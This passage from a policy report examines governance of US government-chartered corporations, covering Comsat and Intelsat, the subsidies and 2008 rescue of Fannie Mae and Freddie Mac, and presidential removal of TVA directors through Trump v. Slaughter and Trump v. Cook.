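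AT&T had favoured satellites in fairly low orbits. Each one would be in range of a ground station for only part of its orbit, so the system would need between fifteen and forty of them. A satellite at about 19,300 nautical miles keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and appears to stand still, and three can cover almost every inhabited area. The high satellites were more complex, but their ground stations were much cheaper, at about $1.3 million each instead of $9.4 million in the estimates that Levin cites. He worried that AT&T would use its influence to keep Comsat in low orbit, or to slow the development of satellites altogether.

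This did not happen with Comsat's first satellite, Early Bird. Hughes Aircraft built it, rather than a carrier's subsidiary. It went into the high orbit after NASA launched it on 6 April 1965, and it began commercial service on 28 June. It had about 240 telephone circuits, more than the latest Atlantic cable at the time. Comsat's structure was only partly responsible for this outcome. NASA's experimental Syncom satellites had already shown that the high orbit worked, so a low one would have been hard to defend.

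### Owners, customers and competitors

AT&T had more control over Comsat's sales than over its choice of satellite. As an ITT executive explains in the COMSAT History Project's *Ted Westfall*, Comsat had a mandate to put up satellites but no customers of its own. It could go into business only if the carriers, which had cables to fill, diverted traffic to it.

Price regulation gave carriers a further reason to prefer cables. Regulators let a carrier charge enough to earn a return on its approved investment, known as its rate base. AT&T could include a new cable in that base but not its voting stock in Comsat, which the 1962 Act excluded. Levin saw that AT&T could send calls by cable and leave the satellites half empty, which would raise Comsat's cost per call and make the cables look cheaper. AT&T would lose something as a shareholder, but it owned less than a third of Comsat. In 1966 the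 FCC largely confined Comsat to selling circuits to the carriers, so Comsat could not easily find other customers to fill the satellites.

The board handled some conflicts of interest by excluding the carriers' directors from discussions. In the COMSAT History Project's *Joseph V Charyk Vol 2*, Comsat's first president says that they stayed out of discussions on how the company should enter the domestic satellite business. That left nine directors, so the three appointed by the US president needed only two allies for a majority. These appointees had the most influence on questions where the carriers' conflict of interest was clearest.

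In 1969 Congress changed the rule that gave the carriers six seats however few shares they held. *Space Law*, JAXA's collection of statutes, reprints the amendment. If the carriers held less than 45 percent of the stock, they would elect five directors, and the number fell in steps as their holdings shrank, reaching zero below 8 percent. AT&T sold its shares in the early 1970s, and the carriers' special seats soon disappeared. This removed the conflict of interest more thoroughly than any voting rule had, but it also removed the division on which the presidential directors' influence depended, because ordinary shareholders now elected all twelve other directors.

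### Intelsat

An international call by satellite requires a ground station at each end, so Comsat needed foreign partners. In August 1964 the first members created Intelsat, a consortium that would own the satellites while each country provided its own ground stations. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and Comsat had 61 percent. *International Satellite Communications and the Law* describes Comsat as the dominant participant in the long negotiations. Some recent plans for an international AI body use Intelsat's voting arrangement as a model.

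Although Comsat held a majority of the votes, it needed partners to pass important decisions. These required the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so Comsat could also block any of them by itself. The founding agreement also limited how far new members could dilute the others' shares, so under its terms Comsat's share could not fall below about 50.6 percent.

Comsat also managed Intelsat. Its staff drew up specifications, negotiated contracts and ran the satellites, and its representative cast the largest vote on the staff's recommendations. European members complained that most of the work went to American manufacturers. Because the American president supervised Comsat's foreign relations by law, they also found it hard to tell its technical recommendations from diplomatic ones. Levin records a related American doubt about whether the United States could disclaim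 responsibility for Comsat's actions abroad when the president appointed three of its directors.

In 1973 the members replaced these terms with permanent agreements that tied each investment share to actual use of the system and limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes. Over the next six years Intelsat's own staff took over the management. As traffic grew elsewhere, Comsat's share fell to about a fifth by the late 1990s. Foreign governments could bargain for these changes because Intelsat needed their ground stations and traffic.

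### The sale

By then private satellite operators and fibre-optic cables were competing for the same business, and Congress had little reason left to protect one American company. The arms maker Lockheed Martin wanted to buy Comsat, but the ownership limits of 1962 were an obstacle. In 1999, after the FCC approved Lockheed as a carrier, it bought 49 percent of Comsat for about $1.2 billion.

Congress removed the limits in March 2000 with the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act (ORBIT Act). It also used the law to press Intelsat to become an ordinary company by threatening its access to the American market. Lockheed Martin bought the rest of Comsat that August, which ended the board and its presidential seats. Intelsat became a private company in July 2001, and the Luxembourg satellite operator SES now owns it. The 1962 charter had reserved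 Congress's right to amend or repeal it at any time. Congress used that right to change who sat on Comsat's board and later to let the company be sold, neither of which the president's three directors could have done.

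## The risk in shared ownership: Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Unlike Comsat, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac raised nearly all their money by borrowing with an implicit government guarantee. The Treasury honoured that guarantee in 2008 and put $187.5 billion into the two companies over the next few years.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from banks and other lenders rather than lending to home buyers themselves. The lenders can then use the cash to make new loans. The two companies keep some of the mortgages, which they finance with debt, and bundle the rest into mortgage-backed securities for investors. They guarantee the payments on these securities in return for a fee. *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015), a study by Federal Reserve economists, reports that the two held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages when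 the government took control of both companies.

### From government body to shareholder company

Fannie Mae began in 1938 as a wholly owned subsidiary of the RFC. A 1954 law turned it into a mixed-ownership corporation, according to Fannie Mae's own history. The Treasury held preferred stock, and lenders that sold it mortgages had to buy common stock. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted this private money to build up and "speed retirement of the government's investment", according to *Fannie and Freddie*, a critical history by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

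Congress took the last step in 1968, more for accounting reasons than for housing policy. The government was adopting a unified budget, which would have counted Fannie Mae's mortgage purchases as federal spending when the Vietnam War was already widening the deficit. Congress therefore split the corporation. Ginnie Mae stayed inside the government, while Fannie Mae went to private shareholders and left the budget but kept its federal charter and public mission.

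Congress created Freddie Mac in 1970 to buy mortgages from savings and loan associations. At first it belonged to the Federal Home Loan Bank System, a group of regional banks that lend to mortgage lenders. Freddie Mac's shares began trading publicly in 1989.

The president kept the right to appoint five of the eighteen directors on each company's board. Like Comsat's three presidential directors, the five could not outvote the directors elected by shareholders. President George W. Bush stopped filling the seats in 2004.

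### How the guarantee lowered borrowing costs

Every prospectus for Fannie Mae's securities stated that the United States did not guarantee them, but investors paid more attention to the charter and related laws. Lucas and Phaup, in *Federal Subsidies and the Housing GSEs*, a 2001 study for the Congressional Budget Office, list the privileges that no other shareholder-owned companies had. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid no state or local income tax, did not have to register their securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and could use the Federal Reserve as their fiscal agent. Federally chartered banks could hold unlimited amounts of their debt, and the Federal Reserve could buy it.

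The Treasury could also lend each company $2.25 billion. That was tiny compared with the $1.1 trillion they owed together, but it suggested that the government would step in during a crisis. Investors reasoned that Congress would not have exempted the companies' securities from its usual safeguards if the securities were risky. The government had also helped troubled GSEs twice before.

If a company owes $1 trillion and pays 0.4 percentage points less interest than a similar company without a federal charter, it saves $4 billion a year, even though Congress has not voted to spend anything. CBO estimated the GSEs' actual overall advantage at 0.41 points. It compared their debt with that of 70 large financial firms and found an advantage of 0.47 points on long-term debt. It assumed 0.15 points on short-term debt, which it took to be a fifth of the total.

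CBO's published subsidy figures measure something broader than one year's interest. They count all the savings that a year's new business will bring over the expected life of the mortgages, discounted to present value. They also include the guarantee's effect on mortgage-backed securities and the exemptions from taxes and fees. Lucas and Torregrosa (2004), in *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs*, give these figures, in billions of dollars:

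| Year | Mortgage borrowers | Kept by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Kept or passed on by the Home Loan Banks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 13.6 |
| 2003 | 13.6 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 23.0 |

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept over a third of their subsidy in 2000 and about a third in 2003. Most of the rest reached home buyers through lower mortgage rates. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the reduction at 0.25 percentage points, which saves $250 in the first year on a $100,000 mortgage. Wayne Passmore, an economist at the Federal Reserve, put it at only 0.07 points, or $70. He had tried to remove the effect of other differences, such as credit risk, between the mortgages the companies could buy and the larger "jumbo" loans they could not.

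The companies replied that their debt was cheap partly because they managed it efficiently, which made it easy for investors to resell. CBO accepted that any such effect would make its estimate of the subsidy too high, but noted that the firms in its comparison also managed their debt to make it easy to resell. Even by CBO's higher estimate of the benefit to borrowers, the subsidy was an expensive way to help them, because billions of dollars a year went elsewhere.

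It was also a subsidy, and the companies could choose its size. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 2000 that its extent depended on how much the companies decided to borrow and guarantee, not on legislation. They had a strong incentive to do more of both, since each earned an average return on shareholders' equity of about 24 percent a year from 1995 to 2000.

### Thin capital and a weak regulator

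A lender normally charges more when a borrower has little capital to absorb losses. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's lenders had much less reason to, because they expected the Treasury to cover any losses the companies could not. So the law had to limit the companies' risk, but the 1992 statute set very low capital minimums. A company needed $2.50 of capital for every $100 of mortgages on its books, and only 45 cents if it sold the mortgages to investors with a guarantee. A loss of half a percent on the guaranteed mortgages would exceed the required capital, but while house prices were rising, the company collected fees on the full $100.

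Congress split supervision between two offices. The Department of Housing and Urban Development set targets for loans that helped people on low and moderate incomes. A new Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), inside the same department, was responsible for the companies' financial safety. It could not raise the minimum capital requirements, nor could it close a failed company and divide the losses among its creditors. Unlike the companies it supervised, it also had to ask Congress for its budget each year.

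This gave the companies an obvious target for lobbying. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the crash, found that the companies spent more than $164 million on lobbying from 1999 to 2008, a small sum compared with the subsidy they were protecting, which was worth several billion dollars a year. Frame and colleagues call the regulatory regime "purposefully weak" and say that opponents portrayed serious reform as an attack on the American Dream. Some legislators had the more respectable objection that if a regulator could impose losses on bondholders, the bondholders might charge more, and so would mortgage lenders.

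The housing targets also helped Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac politically. Between 1996 and 2007, the Department of Housing and Urban Development raised the share of their purchases that had to serve low- and moderate-income households from 40 to 55 percent. Managers could then defend growth and extra risk as part of the public mission, even when shareholders profited.

By 2007 the two companies owned or guaranteed 40 percent of the country's single-family mortgage debt, up from 7 percent in 1981. Their own mortgage holdings had grown from $50 billion to $1.1 trillion.

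### The accounting scandals

In 2003 Freddie Mac admitted that it had understated its past profits, largely to make its earnings look steady. The total turned out to be about $5 billion. CBO could not estimate the value of the company's state tax exemption for that year because Freddie Mac had not published its accounts by April 2004. Fannie Mae's scandal followed later in 2004. The company eventually lowered its reported past profits by $6.3 billion and paid a $400 million penalty, after OFHEO found that managers had manipulated earnings to get bonuses.

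OFHEO responded by making both companies hold extra capital and limiting the size of their portfolios. These measures slowed the growth of the portfolios for a while. But in early 2008, when other lenders were pulling out of the mortgage market, OFHEO removed the portfolio limits and reduced the extra capital requirements so that the companies could buy and guarantee more mortgages.

### The rescue of 2008

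Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had meanwhile taken on riskier business. Loans for at least 90 percent of a home's value rose from 7 percent of Fannie Mae's new purchases in 2003 to 16 percent in 2007, and from 5 to 11 percent of Freddie Mac's. The two also held over $300 billion of mortgage securities put together by private firms. Many of these securities were backed by subprime loans, which are made to borrowers with poor credit.

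Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lost $14.2 billion in the year to June 2008. At that point Fannie Mae reported capital of $41.2 billion and Freddie Mac $12.9 billion, together about 1 percent of the mortgage risk they carried. Both still met the legal minimum, but much of this capital consisted of tax deductions that were useful only if the companies made profits again. Without those deductions, Fannie Mae had $20.6 billion in capital, and Freddie Mac's debts exceeded its assets by $5.5 billion.

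On 30 July Congress let the Treasury invest unlimited sums in the companies and replaced OFHEO with a stronger regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). On 6 September the agency put both companies into conservatorship, a form of government control meant to restore a failing firm without closing it. FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships* notes that both boards consented. The agency took over the powers of the directors, officers and shareholders, and the government immediately replaced the chief executives and directors.

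The Treasury agreed to cover any gap between a company's assets and its debts, at first up to $100 billion each. In return it received senior preferred stock, which had to be paid before any other shares and carried a 10 percent dividend, and the right to buy 79.9 percent of each company's common stock for almost nothing. The government chose 79.9 percent to keep the companies' debts off its own balance sheet. A similar concern had led Congress to sell Fannie Mae in 1968. The Congressional Budget Office still counted the two companies in its budget projections. Its report *The Budgetary Impact of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* explains that it did so because the government was running them for a public purpose.

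The common shares became nearly worthless, but bondholders lost nothing. By 2008 the government could hardly refuse to honour the guarantee, because banks and insurers held huge amounts of the companies' debt and securities, and foreign official institutions, mainly central banks, held almost $1 trillion. A default might also have made investors doubt the government's own credit.

### Was the charter to blame?

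Defenders of the two companies point out that they kept mortgage lending going when private firms could not. They bought loans in Texas in the late 1980s and New England in the mid-1990s, when those regional economies were in trouble. After private securitisation froze in the summer of 2007, the gap between interest rates on jumbo mortgages, which the companies could not buy, and rates on loans they could buy widened from about 0.25 percentage points to 1 point. In the year to mid-2008, the companies took on more than $600 billion of additional mortgage risk.

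They also argue that a nationwide collapse in house prices would have ruined almost any company that dealt only in mortgages. Investment banks, not Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, put together most subprime securities. Few people foresaw the problem. Most critics before the crisis worried that changes in interest rates would bankrupt the companies, and in a 2002 paper Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag judged insolvency very unlikely.

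The housing collapse explains why the mortgages lost so much money, but not why taxpayers had to cover the losses. The Treasury supplied $187.5 billion, about 3.6 percent of the $5.2 trillion of mortgages. The companies already had 1 percent in capital, which suggests that around 5 percent would have been enough. They might have needed less, since they used some of the Treasury's money to pay dividends to the Treasury. Holding more capital would have lowered shareholders' returns and might have raised mortgage rates slightly.

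The benefits to the mortgage market did not clearly require private owners, either. Investors kept buying the companies' securities in 2007 because they trusted the federal government, and Ginnie Mae, which the government owns, also guarantees securities. In testimony to the Senate, Holtz-Eakin (2005), then director of CBO, argued that a well-functioning housing market no longer needed the companies' privileges. The panic two years later makes his argument harder to accept for a crisis. But the panic does not justify the 1968 arrangement, which let shareholders collect profits in good years from a public guarantee that lenders relied on in bad ones.

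### The profit sweep and *Collins v. Yellen*

By 2012 the companies were becoming profitable again. In August the Treasury and FHFA replaced the 10 percent dividend with a "sweep" of nearly all their profits, which stopped them from rebuilding their capital. The Treasury said it wanted to wind them down faster. But according to the Furman Center's *When Will Government Control of Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae End?*, the Obama administration kept asking them to do more, such as helping struggling families stay in their homes. Their share of single-family mortgage debt rose to 47 percent in 2013.

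Shareholders sued over the sweep, and one case, *Collins v. Yellen*, reached the Supreme Court. They argued that FHFA had exceeded its powers as conservator and that its structure was unconstitutional because the president could dismiss its single director only for cause. In June 2021 the Court rejected the first claim because the 2008 law allowed the conservator to act in the interests of the agency and the public it serves, not just those of the companies. The Court agreed that the director's for-cause protection was unconstitutional, but it did not cancel the sweep and told the lower courts to consider whether the protection had harmed the shareholders. President Joe Biden replaced the director on the day of the ruling.

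A regulator whom the president can dismiss at will therefore has the powers of both companies' boards and shareholders. Within days of taking office, Bill Pulte, whom President Donald Trump chose as FHFA director in 2025, replaced many of the directors at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and made himself chairman of both boards. The government can still owe shareholders damages. In a separate suit, a jury found for shareholders over the sweep, and in July 2026 an appeals court upheld a judgment of about $812 million against FHFA, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*. In October, the court refused to rehear the case.

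### Plans to sell shares

In 2025 the Trump administration revived plans to sell shares in the companies to the public. Trump said the government would keep its "implicit guarantees" after a sale. In June 2026 he valued the two companies at a combined $1 trillion, but The Real Deal's *Trump claims Fannie, Freddie are worth combined $1T* (2026) cites an analyst at the investment bank KBW who put them at $200 billion to $250 billion. That month Trump also chose Pulte to serve as acting director of national intelligence while still running FHFA. Martinez (2026) reported in *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions* that analysts expected the extra job to delay any sale.

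The Treasury's existing claim is another obstacle. The companies drew another $4 billion in 2018, bringing the total to $191.5 billion, and *Fannie Mae & Freddie Mac in Conservatorship*, from the reference site PolicyRisk, says they have paid the Treasury more than $300 billion. But those payments were dividends and did not reduce what the companies owed on the senior preferred stock. Since 2019 the Treasury has let them keep more of their profits in exchange for a larger claim. The investor Michael Burry puts the claim at $388 billion and thinks converting it into common stock would dilute existing shareholders by at least 90 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Michael Burry Is Swapping Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac Common Stock*. If his figure and KBW's are both about right, the Treasury's claim is larger than the value of the companies.

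In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he imagined the administration would deal with the companies' ownership in "the next year, the year after" (Mueller 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). His priority was to avoid raising mortgage rates relative to the Treasury's borrowing costs. That goal makes it difficult to sell the companies without a guarantee, but selling them with an implicit one would recreate the arrangement that failed in 2008. Congress could instead write an explicit guarantee and charge for it.

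Two days after Bessent spoke, Trump signed an executive order on housing costs. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Trump Executive Order Addresses Mortgage Insurance, Title Insurance Costs* (2026), the order directs Pulte to have the companies test a way of cancelling borrowers' mortgage insurance sooner and accept cheaper alternatives to title insurance on some refinanced loans. A president who can use the companies this way has less reason to sell them.

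Shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac fell by more than 20 percent on 4 November, after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, according to Reuters' *Fannie Mae et Freddie Mac s'effondrent*. Later that month, *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) treated the effort to privatize the companies as a failure. Both remain in conservatorship after eighteen years.

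## Whether a charter can protect directors from removal

The TVA Act did not specify whether a president could end a director's term early, but Franklin Roosevelt dismissed the TVA's chairman, Arthur Morgan, in March 1938. The courts upheld the dismissal, and President Donald Trump has since dismissed five more directors. Whether a differently worded charter could have protected any of them from removal depends on how much control the Constitution gives a president over the people who carry out the law, and the Supreme Court answered much of that question in June 2026.

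### The quarrel on the TVA board

David Lilienthal and Harcourt Morgan had been outvoting Chairman Arthur Morgan since 1933. In *Transmittal to Congress of the Record of the Removal of the Chairman* (1938), Roosevelt dates the public breach to January 1937, when the chairman seemed to question his colleagues' integrity in a speech and in the press. Roosevelt sent three experienced administrators to the valley. They approved the idea of a general manager, which was apparently the chairman's own, but the directors then disagreed for months about whom to appoint. In late August the chairman repeated his hints. Roosevelt told him to support them with facts or withdraw them, and he replied that he had not meant to attack anyone's integrity.

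By December, eighteen utility companies were challenging TVA's constitutionality in court. During the trial, the chairman accused TVA's own lawyers of unethical conduct and spread the charge widely inside the organisation. John Lord O'Brian, an outside lawyer who had served in the Justice Department under Hoover, reviewed the file and talked to some of the witnesses. He told the chairman that the accusations had no real foundation and were demoralising the lawyers in the middle of the case.

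In January 1938 Lilienthal and Harcourt Morgan complained privately to Roosevelt that the chairman would not help carry out majority decisions and interfered with senior staff. On 3 and 5 March the chairman publicly accused them of dishonesty. One of his examples was their handling of claims by George Berry, a union leader who had since become a senator from Tennessee, and his associates, who wanted millions of dollars for marble deposits on land that TVA had flooded. TVA's lawyers thought the marble worthless and suspected bad faith, but had no direct proof. The majority therefore voted to let an independent expert value the marble without binding either side. The chairman thought this would weaken TVA's case and treated the vote as a sign of dishonesty.

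### Three hearings and a dismissal

Roosevelt summoned the three directors on 11 March and said he wanted to hear about the charges, not about TVA policy. Arthur Morgan, the chairman, read a statement saying that such a meeting could not be useful for finding facts and that proving his charges was "not the work of a morning". Roosevelt asked whether a week or two would be enough, and Morgan did not answer. The other two directors explained their votes on the marble and on two power contracts. They also offered evidence that the chairman had held private talks with utility executives, a large potential customer and an equipment maker while TVA was negotiating with private companies.

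At the second hearing, on 18 March, Morgan gave some facts about the marble but otherwise refused to take part, saying he would answer questions only before a committee of Congress. Roosevelt read out his decision on 21 March, and the removal took effect two days later. In his letter, Roosevelt gave three reasons: Morgan had made libellous charges without justification, had obstructed TVA's work, and had refused to give the president the facts behind his charges.

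Roosevelt conceded that it is hard to say where dissent becomes obstruction on a board with several heads, and that a minority needs some latitude. He was firmer about the refusal to answer, arguing that no president could manage the government if any official could accuse his colleagues and then explain himself only to Congress.

This is Roosevelt's own account, and Morgan had some reason to want a different judge. The president had taken part in the board's disputes since its first year, and the charter let Congress remove a director. A joint congressional committee under Senator Vic Donahey of Ohio heard Morgan's evidence later in 1938. In 1939, when Morgan had been off the board for a year, the committee's majority rejected his charges of dishonesty, while its Republican members dissented.

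### *Myers* and *Humphrey's Executor*

Morgan's chances in court depended on two earlier rulings, which the Supreme Court justices debated again in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The first involved Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon. An 1876 law required the president to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster, but Woodrow Wilson fired Myers without it, and Myers sued for his pay. In 1926 Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, ruled against him. Taft reasoned that a president cannot carry out the laws alone, so he must be able to choose the people who act for him and dismiss those for whom he can no longer be responsible.

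William Humphrey was a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition. Its statute let the president remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal and fired Humphrey without giving any of those reasons. Humphrey died soon afterwards. His executor sued for back pay, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in the executor's favor in 1935. Justice George Sutherland wrote that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power", because it helped Congress with investigations and the courts with remedies, and its other work was "quasi-legislative" or "quasi-judicial". He confined *Myers* to "purely executive officers" and left cases that fell between those officers and FTC commissioners to be decided later.

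### The two removal clauses

Morgan sued for his salary and for a declaration that his removal was unlawful. TVA's lawyers conceded that Roosevelt had not relied on any ground in the Act, though he had held an inquiry and stated his reasons. The court therefore had to decide whether the two removal clauses in the Act were the only ways to remove a director.

One clause of the TVA Act, added to a paragraph about hiring treasurers, let Congress remove a director by concurrent resolution. The other, in section 6, provided for removing a director who used political tests in hiring. Morgan argued that by providing these two methods Congress had ruled out any other. He reasoned that Congress had apparently meant to keep the president out of removals, since a concurrent resolution bypasses him. He also argued that the directors' nine-year terms would do little good if the president could dismiss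 them at will.

In *Morgan v. Tennessee Valley Authority*, the trial judge, Taylor (1939), assumed without deciding that Congress could have protected TVA's directors from removal as it had protected the FTC's commissioners, but he found that it had not. He thought that Congress had to limit the president's removal power expressly or by the clearest implication. The FTC's statute said that the president "may" remove a commissioner for certain faults, which suggests that he may not do so on other grounds. Section 6 of TVA's statute said that he "shall" remove a director for political hiring, which requires removal in that case without restricting it in others.

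The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, agreed. Simons (1940), in *Morgan v. Tennessee Valley Authority*, pointed out that Congress passed the TVA Act after *Myers* and before *Humphrey's Executor*, when its members would have assumed that a president could dismiss the officers he appointed. Congress also knew how to restrict removal, because when it created the office of Comptroller General in 1921, it listed the grounds for removal and added "for no other cause and in no other manner except by impeachment".

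Some of the court's other reasons were weaker. It cited the Senate's confirmation of James Pope as Morgan's successor while the case was pending, after a discussion of whether the seat was vacant, but that vote could hardly settle what both houses had meant in 1933. Simons also listed the president's many supervisory duties under the Act, such as approving how TVA divided a dam's cost among its purposes, but Congress can give a president such duties and still protect directors from dismissal.

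The court also doubted whether Congress could reserve to itself the power to remove directors at its discretion. The Supreme Court later held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot keep a power to remove officers who carry out the laws, except by impeachment. The clause Morgan relied on is therefore probably unenforceable today.

Morgan also argued that TVA resembled the FTC because it made policy on behalf of Congress. Simons replied that TVA built dams, generated electricity and managed government property, and that departments had done much of this work before 1933. TVA's board made by-laws and decisions, as any board does, but it did not judge disputes between citizens, or between citizens and the government. *Humphrey's Executor* therefore did not apply. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1941.

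TVA's directors never had the protection from removal that *Humphrey's Executor* gave to commissioners. Congress had not written it into TVA's charter, and under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning an express clause might have been invalid anyway.

### The removals of 2020 and 2025

For 82 years this made little practical difference, because no president appears to have removed another TVA director. Then in August 2020 Trump dismissed the chairman, Skip Thompson, whom he had appointed, and a second director, Richard Howorth. He objected to TVA's plan to give some of its information-technology work to contractors that used foreign workers, and to the pay of its chief executive, Jeff Lyash. Only the board could dismiss Lyash, so Trump called on the remaining directors to replace him and threatened to fire them too. TVA dropped the outsourcing plan within days, but Lyash stayed until he retired in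 2025.

In his second term Trump removed three directors whom Joe Biden had appointed: Michelle Moore in March 2025, the chairman Joe Ritch at the start of April, and Beth Geer in June. The White House apparently gave no public reasons. The first two dismissals left the board without a quorum. All five removals took place while *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump also fired the two remaining Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute does not list that as a ground for removal. The lower courts sided with Slaughter because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same agency and the same removal clause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that little was left of *Humphrey's Executor* and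 that the Court was overruling anything that might remain.

Roberts began with the text of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president. Officers who carry out the law use the president's power, and voters can hold him responsible for what they do only if he can dismiss them. Roberts also cited the first Congress. In 1789 the House deleted words from a bill that would have made the secretary of foreign affairs "removable by the President", because they might suggest that Congress was granting a power the president already had.

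Roberts was most persuasive about *Humphrey's Executor*. That ruling depended on the claim that the FTC had no executive power. But the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings and sues on behalf of the United States. The Court had also admitted in 1988 that the agency's powers were partly executive even in 1935. The dissenters did not argue otherwise. Roberts also saw no natural limit to Slaughter's position. If Congress could protect the FTC's members whenever it thought this reasonable, it could do the same at the Environmental Protection Agency or in most of the Justice Department.

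Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment and leaves the creation of offices to Congress. She argues that the House in 1789 was debating whether the Senate had to consent to a dismissal, and that no version of the bill dealt with whether Congress could limit the grounds for one. She cites scholars who broadly support the majority's view of the presidency but agree with her about the debate. Her reading seems the better one. It also weakens *Myers*, which relied on the same debate and also concerned the Senate's consent.

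Sotomayor also relied on practice. Congress has protected the members of such commissions since 1887, when it created one to regulate the railroads, and more than a dozen presidents have accepted such laws. Roberts answered that Congress cannot acquire a power by using it often. The Court had struck down the legislative veto in 1983, although Congress had enacted nearly 300 legislative veto provisions over fifty years. These provisions let Congress overrule officials without passing a law.

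The two sides also disagreed about what independence achieves. Sotomayor thought that good government needs continuity and impartiality as well as accountability to the president, and that elected politicians should decide how to balance them. Roberts doubted that protected officials escape politics, because an agency that the president can't control tends to become more obedient to Congress. TVA's early years give him some support, since the corporation needed appropriations and made concessions to farm groups with allies in Congress. But Congress has much less influence over a corporation that funds itself, and if its directors were also protected from removal, they would answer to hardly anyone. Roberts's case for presidential control is therefore stronger for a self-financing corporation than for the FTC.

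The ruling also creates a risk for anyone drafting a charter, because the Supreme Court has usually struck out an invalid removal clause and left the rest of the statute in force. The corporation would keep all its powers, but the president could dismiss its directors at will. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, thought that Congress might never have given the commissions such broad powers if it had expected this. Congress cannot easily take those powers back, because a president can veto the bill and an override requires two-thirds of each house.

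### *Trump v. Cook*

On the same day, the Court refused to let Trump's removal of Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, take effect while her case continued. Trump had announced the removal on social media in August 2025, citing alleged false statements in her mortgage applications. Bill Pulte, the director of FHFA, had referred the allegations to the Justice Department. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued. Roberts (2026) wrote the opinion in *Trump v. Cook* for a majority of five that included all three *Slaughter* dissenters.

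The Federal Reserve Act lets the president remove a governor "for cause" but does not define the phrase. Chief Justice Roberts held that courts can review the president's reason and that "cause" is a substantial threshold. Whether a reason meets it depends largely on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Courts mainly have to decide whether the reason shows that the governor is unfit or the president simply wants a more congenial one. They should defer to the president to some extent but need not be naive. Governor Lisa Cook was also entitled to notice and a chance to respond, which a social media post did not provide.

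Arthur Morgan might have lost even under this standard. Roosevelt gave him three hearings over ten days and cited his conduct in office as grounds for removing him. The directors whom Trump removed would have had better cases, because a disagreement over outsourcing is hard to present as unfitness, and the 2025 removals came with no stated reason for a court to examine.

The remedy in *Cook* was as important as the definition of cause. Myers and Humphrey's executor had sued for back pay, which compensates the person removed but does not protect the board, where a successor may already have been voting. Roberts held that a trial judge could keep Cook in office until the courts decided whether her removal was lawful. With that remedy, a valid for-cause clause can keep board members voting while they challenge their removal.

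The majority justified treating the Federal Reserve differently by pointing to its predecessors, the First and Second Banks of the United States, which had influenced monetary policy without being under full presidential control. In her *Slaughter* dissent, Sotomayor welcomed the result but asked why the principle should apply only to monetary policy, and how closely a modern body must resemble a historical one. Roberts did not offer a test in *Slaughter*. The Federal Reserve itself can now seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, a power that has little to do with the early banks.

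### A corporation that only produces and sells

Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that the Court did not need to define the limits of executive power because the FTC was so clearly executive. He accepted that some offices created by Congress may have no executive power, and that the president's right of removal may not extend to some functions that people outside the executive branch have traditionally performed. He also left open whether that right covers judges on bodies such as the Tax Court. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join this part of the opinion, but five justices did.

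Roberts's examples of federally chartered bodies without executive power included the Boy Scouts, a society of florists and Georgetown University, all of which are private. If the president appoints most of a corporation's board, the corporation is part of the government under the *Lebron* test, at least when citizens assert constitutional rights against it. Its directors would have to argue that they hold public office but exercise no executive power.

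That argument has some basis in *Slaughter*. The FTC counted as executive because it makes rules for outsiders, issues orders to them and takes them to court, whether they agree or not. A company that builds power stations and sells electricity under contract need not do any of this. The Supreme Court also described executive power as carrying out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", which would not naturally describe a sale.

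*Myers* is the main obstacle to protecting directors from removal. Frank Myers ran a post office, which sold stamps and delivered letters, and the Court has treated him as an executive officer for a century. Slaughter herself accepted at oral argument that a president must be free to dismiss such a postmaster. In 1940, the Sixth Circuit similarly classed TVA's work of building dams and generating power as executive. If carrying out a statute is enough to make work executive, it doesn't matter that the work is commercial.

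The tradition of the early banks gives even less support for a for-cause clause. The president could remove the directors he appointed to the Second Bank, which was independent of him only because private shareholders elected most of the board. A corporation modeled on the Second Bank or Comsat could keep the president from controlling its board only because the government would give up most of the seats, and its public directors would be no safer from dismissal.

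TVA would be a poor test of these questions. Its charter has no for-cause clause, so a court could reject a director's claim as Taylor did, without deciding what the Constitution allows. TVA also takes land by eminent domain and decides who may build docks and other structures along its river. A court could call those powers executive without addressing the electricity business.

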